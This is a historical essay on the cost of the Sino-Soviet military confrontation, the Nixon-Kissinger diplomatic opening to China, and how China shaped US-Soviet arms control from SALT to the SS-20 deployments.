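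By 1970 the annual cost of Soviet forces on the Chinese border had risen to nearly 2 billion roubles, or $7 billion. Their share of Soviet defence spending rose from about 3 per cent in 1965 to 7 per cent in 1972. From 1965 to 1972 they cost the equivalent of $40 billion, half of which was spending above the 1965 level. The DIA and the intelligence chiefs of the American army and navy asked readers to treat these figures with "considerable reservation".

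Ashton decided what share of each branch of the Soviet forces was meant for use against China, then weighted the shares by each branch's cost in roubles.

| Share of effort directed at China | 1964 | 1972 | 1976 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Border troops | 45% | 55% | 55% |
| Ground forces | 10% | 26% | 25% |
| Tactical aircraft | 6% | 25% | 21% |
| Helicopters | 9% | 39% | 31% |
| General-purpose navy | 5% | 5% | 4% |
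| All defence spending | 5% | 12% | 11% |

Some of these shares rest on little more than judgement. The Pacific Fleet accounted for about 27 per cent of the Soviet naval effort. Ashton assigned one-sixth of the fleet to China, or 4.5 per cent of the whole naval effort, and called that fraction "rather arbitrary". Assigning half the fleet to China would have raised the figure to 13.5 per cent. Ashton also assigned no weapons research to China, reasoning that only the West posed a technological challenge, and conceded that the approach "to a great extent drives the answer".

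Ashton's 12 per cent for 1972 is well above the CIA's 7 per cent. The CIA's earlier figure left out the navy and the higher levels of command and supply, while Ashton assumed that such support was divided in the same proportions as the fighting forces. The two estimates also used different rouble prices. In 1976 the CIA roughly doubled its estimate of total Soviet defence spending in roubles because new evidence showed that Soviet weapons cost much more to produce than it had thought, not that Soviet forces were larger. Ashton used CIA prices from April 1977, after the revision, so some of the apparent increase in China's share may come from the new prices.

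Even the corrected totals were uncertain. In 1989 Gorbachev announced a defence budget of 77.3 billion roubles, nearly four times the figure Moscow had been publishing, and Western analysts thought even this was too low. A more basic problem is that rouble costs may not measure what the Soviet economy gave up. A tank with a low official price might have used steel and engineers that civilian industry badly needed. The CIA's *Military Economic Estimating* defended the agency's method as accurate enough for American military planners but left this question aside.

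### Bases and the second railway

Moscow had to build much of what the new divisions needed, including permanent garrisons, airfields and nuclear storage sites. Ashton calculated that building in the border regions cost 24 per cent more than around Moscow, but only 8 per cent more than the Soviet average. Analysts at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, had put the extra cost of the eastern forces at 50 per cent. Ashton objected that they had used construction prices from the Siberian north, whereas most of the new bases were along the Trans-Siberian Railway. After allowing for the older equipment in the east, Ashton found that the forces there cost about the same per unit as Soviet forces elsewhere. Ashton's estimate seems better than RAND's, though it partly reflects how poorly Moscow equipped the eastern forces.

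The Trans-Siberian Railway was itself a weakness, because it was the only land route that could supply the Soviet Far East and it ran close to the Chinese border. In 1974 Moscow began a major effort to complete the Baikal-Amur Mainline, a second line farther north. A commonly quoted cost is $14 billion, though conversions from roubles to dollars are unreliable.

China was one reason for the line, but Moscow might well have built it anyway. Soviet planners also wanted to reach Siberian timber and minerals and to carry exports to the Pacific, and work on parts of the route had started in the 1930s, when Japan was the enemy. Attributing the railway's whole cost to the quarrel with China would therefore overstate the burden. Ashton's calculation, however, covers only military spending, so it leaves the railway out.

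### Whether Western Europe became safer

Moscow moved very few divisions from Europe to Asia, so any benefit to NATO was not obvious. An understrength division went from the Moscow district to the Far East in 1964, but the CIA found that Soviet planners deliberately built up their forces in Asia slowly to avoid weakening those facing NATO. Many of the first aircraft added in Asia were old models taken out of storage.

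Soviet military spending is better evidence that NATO benefited. Ashton estimates that China accounted for about 30 per cent of the growth in that spending from 1964 to 1972, and for 40 to 50 per cent of the growth in ground forces and tactical aviation. After 1972 it accounted for less than 5 per cent of the total growth, and spending on forces against the West rose faster. In the year from mid-1975, about 40 per cent of new tactical aircraft still went to the Chinese border, so NATO faced fewer than it otherwise might have.

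These figures show a diversion only if Moscow would otherwise have spent the money on Europe, and it might not have. Khrushchev had been cutting the army, and in February 1965 Moscow announced it had reached his target of 2,423,000 men. Without the quarrel with China, his successors might have kept the army smaller. Ashton suggested they might have spent more on weapons research in the late 1960s, which would have worried Washington in a different way.

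Soviet leaders may have taken on part of the eastern burden by choice. In 1981 the DIA's director formally dissented from part of the joint estimate, arguing that Moscow had enlarged its Far Eastern forces beyond what it needed to defend itself against China.

In a war, the Chinese front would mainly have kept Soviet troops where they were. In 1985 the CIA reported that more than a quarter of Soviet ground and tactical air forces faced east and were equipped and organized for that region. It thought large transfers to or from Europe were unlikely. Distance was one obstacle. According to the 1973 estimate, the Trans-Siberian Railway could carry at most two divisions a day, and only if it carried no combat supplies, so moving 50 divisions would have taken at least 25 days.

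But Moscow did not necessarily need the eastern divisions in Europe. The CIA believed that the Soviet Union and its allies already had more conventional forces there than NATO, and that Moscow would stay on the defensive against China during a war with NATO. In 1981 it judged that the risk of also having to fight China would not stop Moscow from going to war in Europe, and that the Soviet Union could fight on both fronts for some months before supplies became a serious problem.

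The Chinese front probably slowed the growth of the Soviet threat to Western Europe in the late 1960s, and it would have limited Soviet reserves in a long war. But it did little to reduce the force that could have attacked in the first weeks, which NATO feared most.

### What the confrontation cost China

China did not match the Soviet build-up division for division. For the first four years it took few specific countermeasures, and in 1967 and 1968 it moved some 75,000 soldiers out of the north-east, mostly to restore order during the Cultural Revolution. In late 1969 and early 1970 it sent five armies, about 165,000 men, from the south and east to northern and central China. By 1973 about 1.4 million of its 3.2 million ground troops were in the four northern regions, most of them 300 to 500 miles from the border, where fast Soviet units could not easily overrun them.

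The CIA thought that China was still preparing to defend itself in every direction, not only in the north, and that it kept its newly moved armies near main railways so that they could go either way. China's army, like its missiles, had to serve against both rivals.

China's heavier cost was probably industrial. In 1964 Mao launched the Third Front, a secret programme to build factories, railways and power stations deep inside China, where they might survive an invasion or bombing. Planners put many plants in narrow valleys or caves, far from suppliers and customers. According to later official Chinese figures, the programme cost about 200 billion yuan by 1980, close to 40 per cent of state investment in construction over the period. This share is not directly comparable with the 12 per cent in Ashton's estimate, which is a share of military spending, but it suggests that preparing for war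 distorted China's economy more than the Chinese front distorted the Soviet one.

Moscow was responsible for only part of this cost. Mao began the programme as the United States was escalating the war in Vietnam, before the Soviet build-up had started, and the border fighting of 1969 then accelerated it. After 1971, as American troops left Vietnam and relations with Washington improved, Beijing shifted investment back towards the coast, although the Soviet divisions remained in the north.

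## The American opening to China in diplomatic records

China and the United States began to talk again through messages that often took more than a month to arrive. Washington had no embassy in Beijing, and Nixon and Kissinger wanted to keep the State Department's role small, so they asked leaders on good terms with China to speak for them.

### Messages through Pakistan and Romania

On 1 August 1969, during a trip around the world, Nixon asked Pakistan's president, Yahya Khan, to tell China's leaders that he wanted better relations. No American record of this conversation had surfaced when the National Security Archive (2004), a research institute in Washington, published documents on the opening. The best account came from Pakistan's ambassador, Agha Hilaly, who described it to a White House aide four weeks later. According to Hilaly, Nixon had said that Asia could not "move forward" with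 China isolated, and that the United States would not join any arrangement to isolate it. The aide explained that Yahya only needed to mention this at some natural moment, but by then Yahya had apparently already passed it on.

In Bucharest on 2 and 3 August, Nixon asked the Romanian leader, Nicolae Ceaușescu, to mediate as well. Ceaușescu left the request out of his report to his party's leaders. His prime minister, Ion Gheorghe Maurer, told Zhou Enlai about it only on 7 September, when he happened to stop in Beijing on his way to Ho Chi Minh's funeral.

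Two days after Maurer's stop, Kosygin asked through the Vietnamese for a meeting with the Chinese. Maurer's news seems to have helped Kosygin get the meeting, because Chinese leaders expected talks with Moscow to make the Americans more eager. But Washington said very little in public. Burr mentions an early September speech in which Under Secretary of State Elliot Richardson tried to avoid any hint of collusion with Moscow, but his audience was a conference of political scientists. Later that month, Mao and Zhou wrongly concluded that Washington supported Moscow and was waiting to join a Sino-Soviet war late, on the winning side.

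Yet on 25 September Zhou told the French ambassador that Washington had not tried to worsen the Sino-Soviet quarrel. He may have been less sure of American hostility than he sounded in private, or he may have said this so that the French would repeat it in Washington, as they did.

The United States made its first concrete gesture on 10 October, when Kissinger told Hilaly that it would withdraw two destroyers from the Taiwan Strait, which the American navy had patrolled since 1950. He presented this as an important concession, although the administration had already decided on it to save money. The message reached Zhou about 14 November, a week after Washington had publicly announced the end of the patrol.

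Meanwhile, on 27 October the American consul general in Hong Kong made a routine inquiry about two Americans whom China had held since February, when their yacht strayed into Chinese waters. The Chinese foreign ministry mistook this for a test of China's attitude and on 7 November advised Mao to free the two Americans. Mao agreed in early December. Hilaly then told Kissinger that the release was a direct reply to the message about the destroyers. This can be only partly true, since the ministry had given its advice before that message reached Zhou.

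| Signal | Sent | Received | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senator Mike Mansfield's request to meet Zhou, written with White House help | 17 June 1969 | 26 July | 39 days |
| Nixon's message through Romania | 3 August 1969 | 7 September | 35 days |
| Nixon's order to his ambassador in Warsaw to approach the Chinese there | 9 September 1969 | 3 December | 85 days |
| Kissinger's message about the destroyers | 10 October 1969 | About 14 November | 35 days |
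| Zhou's message inviting an envoy | 21 April 1971 | 27 April | 6 days |

The American ambassador in Warsaw, Walter Stoessel, finally carried out his order to contact the Chinese by cornering a Chinese interpreter at a Yugoslav reception. The two governments resumed their ambassadorial talks on 20 January 1970, and the Chinese envoy said China wanted to "fundamentally improve relations".

### The four marshals' reports

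In early 1969, Mao asked for fresh advice from four marshals whom radicals had pushed out of policymaking: Chen Yi, Ye Jianying, Xu Xiangqian and Nie Rongzhen. Their report of 11 July, *A Preliminary Evaluation of the War Situation* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 1969), was the first official Chinese analysis to treat world politics as a triangle. They argued that each larger power hesitated to attack China because of the other. The United States, bogged down in Vietnam, did not want to give Moscow an opening elsewhere, and the Soviet Union did not dare fight on two fronts. They believed Washington wanted to "watch a fight between two tigers" and might then take over Eastern Europe. The marshals still advised China to oppose both powers.

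By 17 September, after the fighting in Xinjiang and the reports of a possible Soviet strike, the marshals had gone further. In *Our Views about the Current Situation* (1969), they wrote that Moscow's decision on war depended largely on the American attitude. Soviet leaders feared that China might side with the United States, which made an attack less likely. China could gain some protection from this fear even before Washington had promised anything, so it should accept the American offer of ambassadorial talks when the time was right.

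In *Further Thoughts by Marshal Chen Yi on Sino-American Relations*, Chen (1969) added some ideas of his own, which he called "wild". He proposed talks between ministers or even higher officials, without preconditions. He thought China and the United States could gradually settle the Taiwan question there.

Historians often quote the marshals as advising Mao to play the "card of the United States". The phrase comes from an account of the marshals' discussions by Xiong Xianghui, an aide to Zhou who took notes at them, and is not in the translated extracts of either report. The extracts also come from Xiong's memoir, which was published in 1992, after the opening had succeeded. The memoir shows that the idea was being discussed in September 1969, but not that it persuaded Mao. The marshals had written that Moscow dared not start a major war, yet a month later most of China's leaders, including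 all four marshals, left Beijing because they feared a Soviet attack.

### A missed invitation

The Warsaw talks soon lapsed. Zhou later told Kissinger that the American invasion of Cambodia in 1970 and the fighting in Laos in early 1971 had interrupted contacts.

Mao also tried to reach Nixon through the American journalist Edgar Snow. On National Day, 1 October 1970, he had Snow stand beside him above Tiananmen Square, and on 18 December he told Snow that he would gladly talk with Nixon, whether Nixon came as a tourist or as president. Allen Whiting, who had warned Kissinger in 1969 about a Soviet attack, suggested sending someone to question Snow. John Holdridge, the China specialist on Kissinger's staff, advised against it because Snow was a leftist. As the National Security Archive points out, Nixon could have learned of the invitation months before Snow published it in *Life* magazine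 at the end of April 1971.

Zhou had also sent a message through Pakistan that December. According to The Wire China's *The Road to Beijing* (2021), Kissinger reasoned that China must have a deeper need to invite the envoy of a capitalist power it reviled. Nixon replied on 16 December. Zhou did not answer for four months, but in March he told a former Japanese foreign minister that relations with the United States might suddenly improve. In April China invited an American table-tennis team, and Nixon relaxed restrictions on trade and travel. Zhou's answer reached the White House on 27 April. He offered to receive an envoy publicly and suggested Kissinger, among others.

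Nixon insisted on secrecy. According to a State Department history, the Departments of State, Defense and Commerce and the CIA kept writing studies of China policy until July 1971 without knowing about the approach to Beijing. The secrecy avoided leaks and objections, but it also meant American officials could contradict their own president. While Nixon was arranging his visit to China, a State Department spokesman said that Taiwan's legal status was undetermined, the position Beijing most resented. The historian Nancy Bernkopf Tucker adds another drawback, that Nixon and Kissinger worked with so few staff that they rarely thought about Taiwan.

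### What each side offered in July 1971

Kissinger flew secretly from Pakistan to Beijing on 9 July and spent 17 hours with Zhou over two days. His hosts worried about the secrecy. In his report to Nixon, *My Talks with Chou En-lai* (1971), Kissinger wrote that they seemed to wonder whether he was ashamed to meet them. They still remembered that an American secretary of state had refused to shake Zhou's hand in 1954.

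Zhou wanted to talk about Taiwan first. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* for 9 July shows that Kissinger separated the military question from the political one. He said two-thirds of the American forces on Taiwan were there because of wars elsewhere in Asia, and Nixon would withdraw them soon after the war in Indochina ended. The remaining third would leave as relations with Beijing improved. Politically, Washington would not support "two Chinas", "one China, one Taiwan" or the Taiwanese independence movement. Kissinger said Nixon could not recognize Beijing as China's sole government within the next year and a half, but could settle the matter early in a second term. He added that Nixon had not yet discussed the military decisions with Congress or the bureaucracy.

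Zhou answered that the prospects for diplomatic relations were now "hopeful". He had received a lot, but much of it depended on Nixon being re-elected and staying in office. Nixon won the election but resigned in 1974, and the two countries did not normalize relations until 1979.

Kissinger tied most of the troop withdrawals to Vietnam, which gave China a reason to want the war to end. Zhou asked sympathetic questions about the American position on the first day, then took a harder line on the second and accused the United States of aggression. On the last morning he was unexpectedly forthcoming, saying that he would talk to Hanoi after the announcement of Nixon's trip, that the Vietnamese communists' peace proposals were negotiable, and that Hanoi might be more generous than the Americans expected. He did not promise to pressure Hanoi or to get a result. North Vietnam launched a major offensive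 in March 1972, a month after Nixon's visit, so the hints brought Washington no quick relief.

In the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* for 10 July, Zhou described the worst case China had to prepare for, in which the Soviet Union would occupy everything north of the Yellow River, the United States everything south of the Yangtze, and Japan the eastern land between the two rivers. Kissinger promised that the United States would never collude with others against China and would consult Beijing before any major step that affected Chinese interests. He also offered to explain the American arms talks with Moscow.

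These transcripts record what Zhou and Kissinger said, which is not always what they knew or wanted. Zhou told Kissinger that China had never sent combat forces to help Hanoi, only crews to build bridges and repair roads. But according to the translators' notes on the marshals' first report, China sent 320,000 engineering and anti-aircraft troops between 1965 and 1969. Each side also insisted that the other had first proposed the presidential visit, and they spent much of a night looking for wording that hid the disagreement.

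The time spent on a subject is a poor guide to its importance. Taiwan took up about a third of the first meeting, according to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, and Zhou complained at length about Japan. Yet Kissinger thought that fear of the Soviet Union mattered most. Perhaps the best sign, in his view, was that Zhou preferred Nixon to meet the Soviet leaders first, saying that China feared nobody but did not want unnecessary trouble. Kissinger's inference is reasonable, but it rests on one request, and he was reporting his own diplomatic triumph to Nixon.

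Later American officials reasoned similarly. *Mao Tse-tung and the Sino-Soviet Dispute*, a briefing paper for President Ford held at his presidential library, inferred that China feared invasion because the thaw with Washington came during a military confrontation with Moscow. Chen and Wilson, who worked from Chinese documents, call that confrontation one of the most important reasons for the opening but not a complete explanation. Historians still disagree about the other reasons.

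### The India-Pakistan war of December 1971

A crisis in South Asia first tested the new relationship in 1971, before Nixon visited Beijing. Pakistan's army was fighting a rebellion in East Pakistan, now Bangladesh, and millions of refugees fled to India. China and the United States both supported Pakistan, whose president had carried messages between them. In July Zhou told Kissinger that China could not "sit idly by" if India attacked. The Soviet Union armed India and signed a friendship treaty with it in August.

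Indian troops entered East Pakistan on 22 November, and Pakistan attacked India on 3 December. By then, American diplomats could reach the Chinese much faster, because Beijing had joined the United Nations in October and its ambassador there, Huang Hua, could meet Kissinger in New York. They met in an apartment that Kissinger's staff had chosen for privacy, according to the State Department's *Documents on China, 1969–1972*.

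On 10 December 1971 Kissinger told Huang that China must decide for itself what to do. He added that if China saw the war as a threat to its security and acted, the United States would oppose anyone who interfered with it. He plainly meant the Soviet Union. In November 1969 he had thought that supporting China would be practically a declaration of war on Moscow, but two years later he was offering some support to a Chinese government that the United States did not recognize.

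Kissinger did not say whether that support would mean weapons, diplomacy or force. He was worried about American credibility. Weapons and Warfare, a military history website, quotes him telling Nixon that if Pakistan broke up completely, the Chinese would conclude that the Americans were "just too weak" to be useful.

On 12 December Huang asked for an urgent meeting. By Kissinger's later account, he and Nixon thought that China was about to attack India and decided to stand by China if the Soviet Union responded. But Huang had come to discuss a ceasefire resolution at the United Nations. That day Nixon also used the hot line, the emergency link between Washington and Moscow, to call for an end to the fighting. The State Department's *Message From the Government of the United States* (1971) shows that Washington later gave Beijing a dated list of these exchanges with Moscow, as Kissinger had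 promised. Pakistan's forces in the east surrendered on 16 December, and the war ended the next day.

China did not attack, so Washington's promise went untested. The war showed that Kissinger would share information about a crisis with Beijing as it unfolded. It also showed how easily a state can misjudge a new partner. Nixon and Kissinger had prepared for a confrontation with Moscow over a move that China was apparently not planning.

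### Nixon in Beijing and the Shanghai Communiqué

Nixon met Mao on 21 February 1972, the first day of his visit. Mao avoided detail and asked him to "do a little less briefing", according to *The Kissinger Transcripts*, a book of records edited by Burr. Their officials did most of the bargaining.

On 23 February, Kissinger briefed Ye Jianying, one of the four marshals, on Soviet forces along the Chinese border. He said that even senior American intelligence officials did not know about the meeting. According to the State Department summary, the information covered both conventional and strategic weapons. Kissinger also gave Beijing sensitive intelligence on other occasions, including satellite photographs. *The Kissinger Transcripts* concludes that, in sharing intelligence, he treated China as well as he treated America's NATO allies and better than the Soviet Union.

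The briefings helped China prepare for a Soviet attack. They also made American promises not to collude with Moscow easier to believe, because Moscow would have been furious to learn of the briefings. They served Washington's interests too, since details of the Soviet build-up gave China more reason to value American friendship, and China had few ways of checking what it heard.

The two sides published the Shanghai Communiqué at the end of the visit. It set out each side's views separately on matters such as Vietnam and Korea, instead of hiding disagreements as most joint statements do. Both governments said they would not seek hegemony in Asia and the Pacific and would oppose any other country that did, but they did not name the Soviet Union.

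Taiwan was the hardest part of the communiqué to write. In the White House's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1972) from the night of 25 February, Kissinger joked that he had started rejecting his own drafts. China declared that Taiwan was a Chinese province. The United States acknowledged that Chinese people on both sides of the strait believed there was one China and that Taiwan was part of it, and said it did not challenge this. It reaffirmed its interest in a peaceful settlement. It also said its final aim was to withdraw all its forces from Taiwan, and promised to reduce them as tension in the area fell.

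The published text gave China less than Kissinger had offered in private. It did not reject Taiwanese independence outright or mention recognition in a second term. Nixon could therefore defend it at home, but Beijing had to rely on spoken promises that the American public had not heard.

### The effect on Moscow

Soviet leaders had worried about an American opening to China since at least 1969, when that worry was probably one reason Kosygin flew to Beijing. The question is whether the opening made them agree to receive Nixon sooner than they otherwise would have.

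The dates suggest that the opening to China helped bring about the Moscow summit. Nixon announced his China trip on 15 July 1971, and on 12 October he announced that he would visit Moscow in May 1972. But on 10 July, before either announcement, Kissinger had told Zhou that Washington and Moscow had already agreed in principle to a summit. *Soviet Union, October 1971–May 1972* prints Kissinger's briefing of White House staff, which includes the official explanation that recent progress in other negotiations had made the meeting worthwhile. Neither government would have cited China in a joint announcement, so this explanation does little to rule out a Chinese influence. However, the progress was real and could have led to a summit by itself.

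Moscow also went ahead with the summit after Nixon ordered the mining of North Vietnam's ports on 8 May 1972, two weeks before it was due to begin. Soviet leaders may have feared that cancelling would push Washington closer to Beijing, but they also wanted an arms agreement and more trade. The American tapes and telephone records from 1971 contain frequent discussion of how the opening affected Moscow, but they show only what Nixon and Kissinger believed about Soviet motives. Dobrynin's reports are of limited help because he wrote relatively little about China. The evidence best supports a modest effect, with the opening probably helping to settle the summit's timing but having much less to do with the decision to hold one.

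Washington took care not to make Beijing feel betrayed. On 9 October 1971, three days before the summit announcement, an American general in Paris gave the Chinese ambassador the text Kissinger planned to use. In April 1972, according to the State Department, Kissinger's deputy Alexander Haig told Huang Hua about Kissinger's preparatory talks in Moscow.

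## A third power outside the talks in arms control records

China had no seat at the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), which Washington and Moscow opened in November 1969, but it affected them from the start. According to the CIA's *Soviet Thinking About the Danger of a Sino-US Rapprochement*, Moscow turned to SALT only after it had calmed the border conflict. The dates are consistent with this account, since Washington said in June that it was ready to begin and Moscow answered on 20 October, the day the Sino-Soviet border talks opened.

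### The Soviet offer of 1970

In April 1970 the talks moved to Vienna. Vladimir Semenov, who led the Soviet delegation, wanted the two powers to guard against accidental launches and a "provocative attack by a third party". Gerard Smith, the chief American negotiator, reported this in a telegram quoted in the notes to his *Letter From the Chief of the Delegation* (1970). Semenov's only concrete example was a limit on where missile submarines could patrol. He may have feared that a missile from an unidentified submarine would set the two powers against each other. But the same limit would have kept American submarines away from Soviet coasts, which Moscow wanted anyway.

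Washington was wary of anything that looked like a partnership. It had Smith's reply of 12 May rewritten to avoid any "implication of possible establishment of joint systems", according to a record in the National Security Archive's collection (1973).

In early July Semenov went further and handed Smith a note at a concert. The journalist John Newhouse made the episode public in *Cold Dawn*, his 1973 history of the talks. By his account, Moscow proposed that the two powers act together to stop a provocative attack if they learned of it in advance, or to punish the guilty country if they were too late.

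According to the State Department record, Kissinger raised the note with Dobrynin on 9 July and said it seemed "almost to suggest a form of alliance" against countries that had committed provocative acts. Dobrynin replied that the delegation in Vienna had written the text, that he had doubted it himself, and that Moscow would drop the clause if Washington objected. But Dobrynin also called an agreement on provocative attack the major political fact for the Soviet Union.

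Newhouse wrote that Washington rejected Moscow's proposal almost at once, but the memorandum records a less blunt response. Kissinger said the proposal would significantly change the postwar international order, and that Nixon thought so political a matter belonged at a higher level than SALT. He then used the proposal to press for a summit. He kept it out of the arms talks but did not rush to discourage Moscow's interest in a larger understanding.

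Washington had good reasons to refuse. Britain and France were also third nuclear states, so a pact against such states would have alarmed NATO. Nixon was trying to open contact with Beijing. Moscow might also have decided for itself what counted as provocative. It had called the Zhenbao fighting an armed provocation, so the United States could have shared responsibility for a Soviet attack on China after the next border clash.

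The United States and the Soviet Union settled for a much more limited agreement. In the U.S. Department of State's *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War* (1971), signed that September, they promised to guard against accidental launches and to warn each other if one happened, but they did not promise to act against any other country.

China also came up in the talks on anti-ballistic missiles (ABMs), which were meant to shoot down incoming warheads. In June 1970 Kissinger told Nixon that Moscow's idea of a limited deal was to restrict ABMs to defence against attacks by third countries. Nixon wrote "very significant! China. Phase II" beside this, according to the Office of the Historian's *Round Two at Vienna, April 18–August 13, 1970*. "Phase II" probably meant the second stage of the American ABM programme, whose purposes included protecting the country against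 a small Chinese attack.

The ABM Treaty of 1972 limited the United States and the Soviet Union to two defended sites each, with 100 interceptors per site. Both wanted their own missiles to be able to get through, but the limits helped the smaller nuclear powers more. An extensive Soviet defence might have stopped the few missiles China could still fire after a disarming strike, so China gained some security from a treaty it had not negotiated.

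### From a bilateral pact to the agreement of 1973

Moscow tried again in May 1972, proposing a treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union would renounce the use of nuclear weapons against each other. The treaty would also have given some protection to each side's allies, but China was no longer an ally of either. By signing, Washington would in effect have accepted that Moscow could use nuclear weapons against China without involving the United States.

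Kissinger told the Chinese that Washington could not consider an agreement that implied a right to use nuclear weapons against other countries. He also asked Moscow what its draft would allow. The Soviet reply reached him on 7 September and appears in the Office of the Historian's *Message From the Soviet Leadership to President Nixon*.

Moscow said that if one power attacked the other's allies with conventional weapons, the other could use nuclear weapons to defend them. But both should "localize" such a war and avoid targeting each other's territory. This would have worried West Germans, whose country was the likeliest battlefield. In two other cases, Moscow said, the treaty had to forbid the powers from using nuclear weapons against each other. One was a war involving a country to which neither had treaty obligations, such as a Middle Eastern state. The other was a serious upset to the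 world balance, for which the Americans had given the example of foreign troops entering India. Moscow asked when the treaty would apply at all without these prohibitions.

The rule for countries without a treaty plainly applied to China, though the message did not discuss an attack on China. The previous December, during the India-Pakistan war, Kissinger had offered China some American support against Soviet interference. The Soviet draft would have ruled out nuclear weapons as part of any such support.

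Washington had little interest in the treaty as drafted but did not want to turn Moscow down while détente was going well. So Kissinger kept negotiating and changed what the text meant. Thomas Brimelow, a senior British diplomat, secretly helped him and wrote much of the new wording. Neither Britain nor China was part of the negotiation, but Kissinger also showed Chinese diplomats each Soviet draft.

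| | Soviet proposal of 1972 | Agreement signed in June 1973 |
|---|---|---|
| Main commitment | Not to use nuclear weapons against each other | To make the removal of the danger of nuclear war an objective of policy |
| Force covered | Nuclear weapons | The threat or use of any force that could endanger peace |
| Allies | Protected, but each power could use nuclear weapons to defend its own | Protected, with existing commitments unchanged |
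| China and other outsiders | Unprotected | Protected in the same words as the allies |

Nixon and Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, signed the United Nations' *Agreement on the prevention of nuclear war* (1974), as it appears in the UN treaty series, in Washington on 22 June 1973. Its main articles are short:

- Article I sets the objective and commits both to act so as to exclude nuclear war between them, and between either of them and other countries.
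- Article II has each refrain from threatening or using force against the other, the other's allies or other countries, where this may endanger peace.
- Article IV requires urgent consultations if relations between any countries seem to risk a nuclear war involving either power.
- Article VI preserves the right of self-defence and each power's obligations to allies and others.

Article II depends on its last condition, and a government that wants to use force can always say that peace was not in danger. The agreement also included no inspections or penalties. It was closer to a statement of good conduct than to the arms limits of 1972.

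### What Brezhnev said and how Beijing answered

Kissinger worked on the text with Brezhnev in early May 1973 at Zavidovo, a hunting reserve outside Moscow. On 15 May he briefed Han Xu, deputy head of China's new liaison office in Washington, in the Map Room of the White House. The Chinese wanted the meeting kept secret, and the two men agreed on a cover story in case anyone saw them.

According to the State Department record, Kissinger said that Brezhnev denounced China at a picnic after a hunt, with only Kissinger and an interpreter present. Brezhnev said their two countries had a "joint obligation" to stop China from becoming a big nuclear power, and asked whether the United States considered China an ally. Kissinger said it was a friend, not an ally. Brezhnev answered that the Americans could have any friends they wanted, but Washington and Moscow "should be partners". Kissinger said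 he recognized no joint responsibility. On the last day, Dobrynin told him that Brezhnev had been serious about what he said.

This version comes from Kissinger, who was speaking to Chinese diplomats and had a strong reason to show how firmly he had defended their country. Its substance is believable because it matches the concert note and the Soviet soundings of 1969. Brezhnev's intent is less clear, since "joint obligation" could have meant an attack, or only shared diplomatic pressure and a promise not to help China.

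Kissinger gave Han the latest draft with American comments. The CIA later released an annotated draft that may be a copy. According to the comments, the draft weakened a Soviet "obligation" and added a paragraph stating that American-Soviet relations were not directed against third countries. The two powers had already used that sentence in their Basic Principles of May 1972 (The American Presidency Project, 1972). The Chinese already had the Soviet SALT proposal, and Kissinger also promised Han the American one by the end of the week.

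He gave Han two main arguments for signing. The agreement would gain time, and it would oblige Moscow to consult Washington before using force. If Soviet leaders attacked China without consulting Washington, they would break a promise to the United States. That would give Washington a legal basis for acting with China, which it lacked because the two countries had no treaty.

Chinese leaders did not accept this. In 1972 Huang Hua had called the Soviet proposal a naked attempt at nuclear hegemony over the world, and complained that it protected only the two powers and their allies. By 1973 Kissinger had met the complaint about protection, but Beijing still denounced the agreement as "U.S.-Soviet nuclear hegemony" shortly before the signing. Kissinger replied that Washington took China's views extremely seriously but would go ahead. He said that if Washington wanted hegemony with Moscow, it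 would not need an agreement, because it had plenty of offers without one.

The disagreement centered on Article IV, which would require Washington and Moscow to consult if the Soviet Union and China came close to nuclear war. Kissinger saw this as a restraint on the Soviet Union. To Beijing, it looked like two larger powers discussing China's fate without China, much as Davydov had tried to do over lunch in 1969. Mao had told Kissinger in February that he suspected the West of wanting to turn Soviet power eastward. Both readings fit the text, but the Chinese one took more account of how little Beijing could do if Washington changed its mind.

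The Arab-Israeli war tested the agreement four months after it was signed, though no Sino-Soviet crisis ever did. On 24 October 1973 Brezhnev wrote to Nixon that the Soviet Union might send troops to the Middle East alone if the United States would not join it. The United States put its forces on worldwide alert before replying. The letter was a consultation of sorts but also a threat, and Nixon's advisers treated it as a threat. Kissinger later wrote that the agreement had "achieved little that was positive".

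### Counting the weapons of third countries

Third-country forces are the nuclear weapons of states outside a two-party negotiation. They make it hard to define an equal agreement. Suppose Washington and Moscow each accept a limit of 1,000 warheads, while Britain and France, both American allies, have 200 between them. Moscow could then face 1,200 warheads with only 1,000 of its own.

| | Soviet limit | American limit | Warheads Moscow faces | Warheads Washington faces |
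|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal limits | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,200 | 1,000 |
| Moscow gets compensation | 1,200 | 1,000 | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| Equal but lower limits | 300 | 300 | 500 | 300 |

Under equal limits, Moscow faces 200 more warheads than Washington does. Giving Moscow 200 extra in compensation would make the two alliances equal, but Washington would then have to defend a treaty that gave its main rival a larger arsenal than its own. The case for compensation depends heavily on whether the allies would fight together. France in particular insisted that it alone would decide when to use its weapons.

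The last row shows why third-country forces matter more as arsenals shrink. The extra 200 warheads are a fifth of the first limit but two-thirds of the last. Compensation can also worry a fourth country, because Moscow might say it needed 200 more warheads to offset Britain and France but could aim them at China.

This dispute continued throughout SALT. The Interim Agreement of May 1972 froze missile numbers for five years and let the Soviet Union have more missile submarines than the United States. Semenov still made a formal statement about Britain and France. He said Moscow accepted that the United States and its allies could together have 50 modern missile submarines with 800 launchers. The United States had 41 with 656 launchers, which left nine submarines and 144 launchers for Britain and France. If the allies built more, the Soviet Union would claim the right to add the same number.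 Smith answered that Washington did not accept this reasoning.

Moscow dropped its demand for an allowance to offset British, French and Chinese forces in November 1974, when Brezhnev and President Ford met at Vladivostok. A Reagan Library summary of the summits describes the resulting "equal aggregates", meaning the same total for each side. Each could have 2,400 missiles and bombers. Moscow could accept this because the British and French forces were tiny compared with that total.

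The negotiators also left some weapons out of the count. In July 1970 Dobrynin asked Kissinger how to weigh Soviet intermediate-range missiles against American aircraft based near the Soviet Union. Kissinger suggested counting neither, and Dobrynin saw no insurmountable problem. Excluding both removed an obstacle to SALT but left Moscow free to build as many intermediate-range missiles as it liked.

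### The SS-20 in Europe and Asia

From 1977 the Soviet Union deployed the SS-20, an intermediate-range missile that could carry three warheads about 5,000 km. It moved on a truck, which made it hard to find and easy to relocate. By the mid-1980s Moscow had about 440 of them, including about 170 in Asia, where they could reach all of China and Japan. In response to the deployment, NATO decided in 1979 to station American missiles in Western Europe while offering to negotiate. Talks on intermediate-range nuclear forces (INF) opened in Geneva in November 1981.

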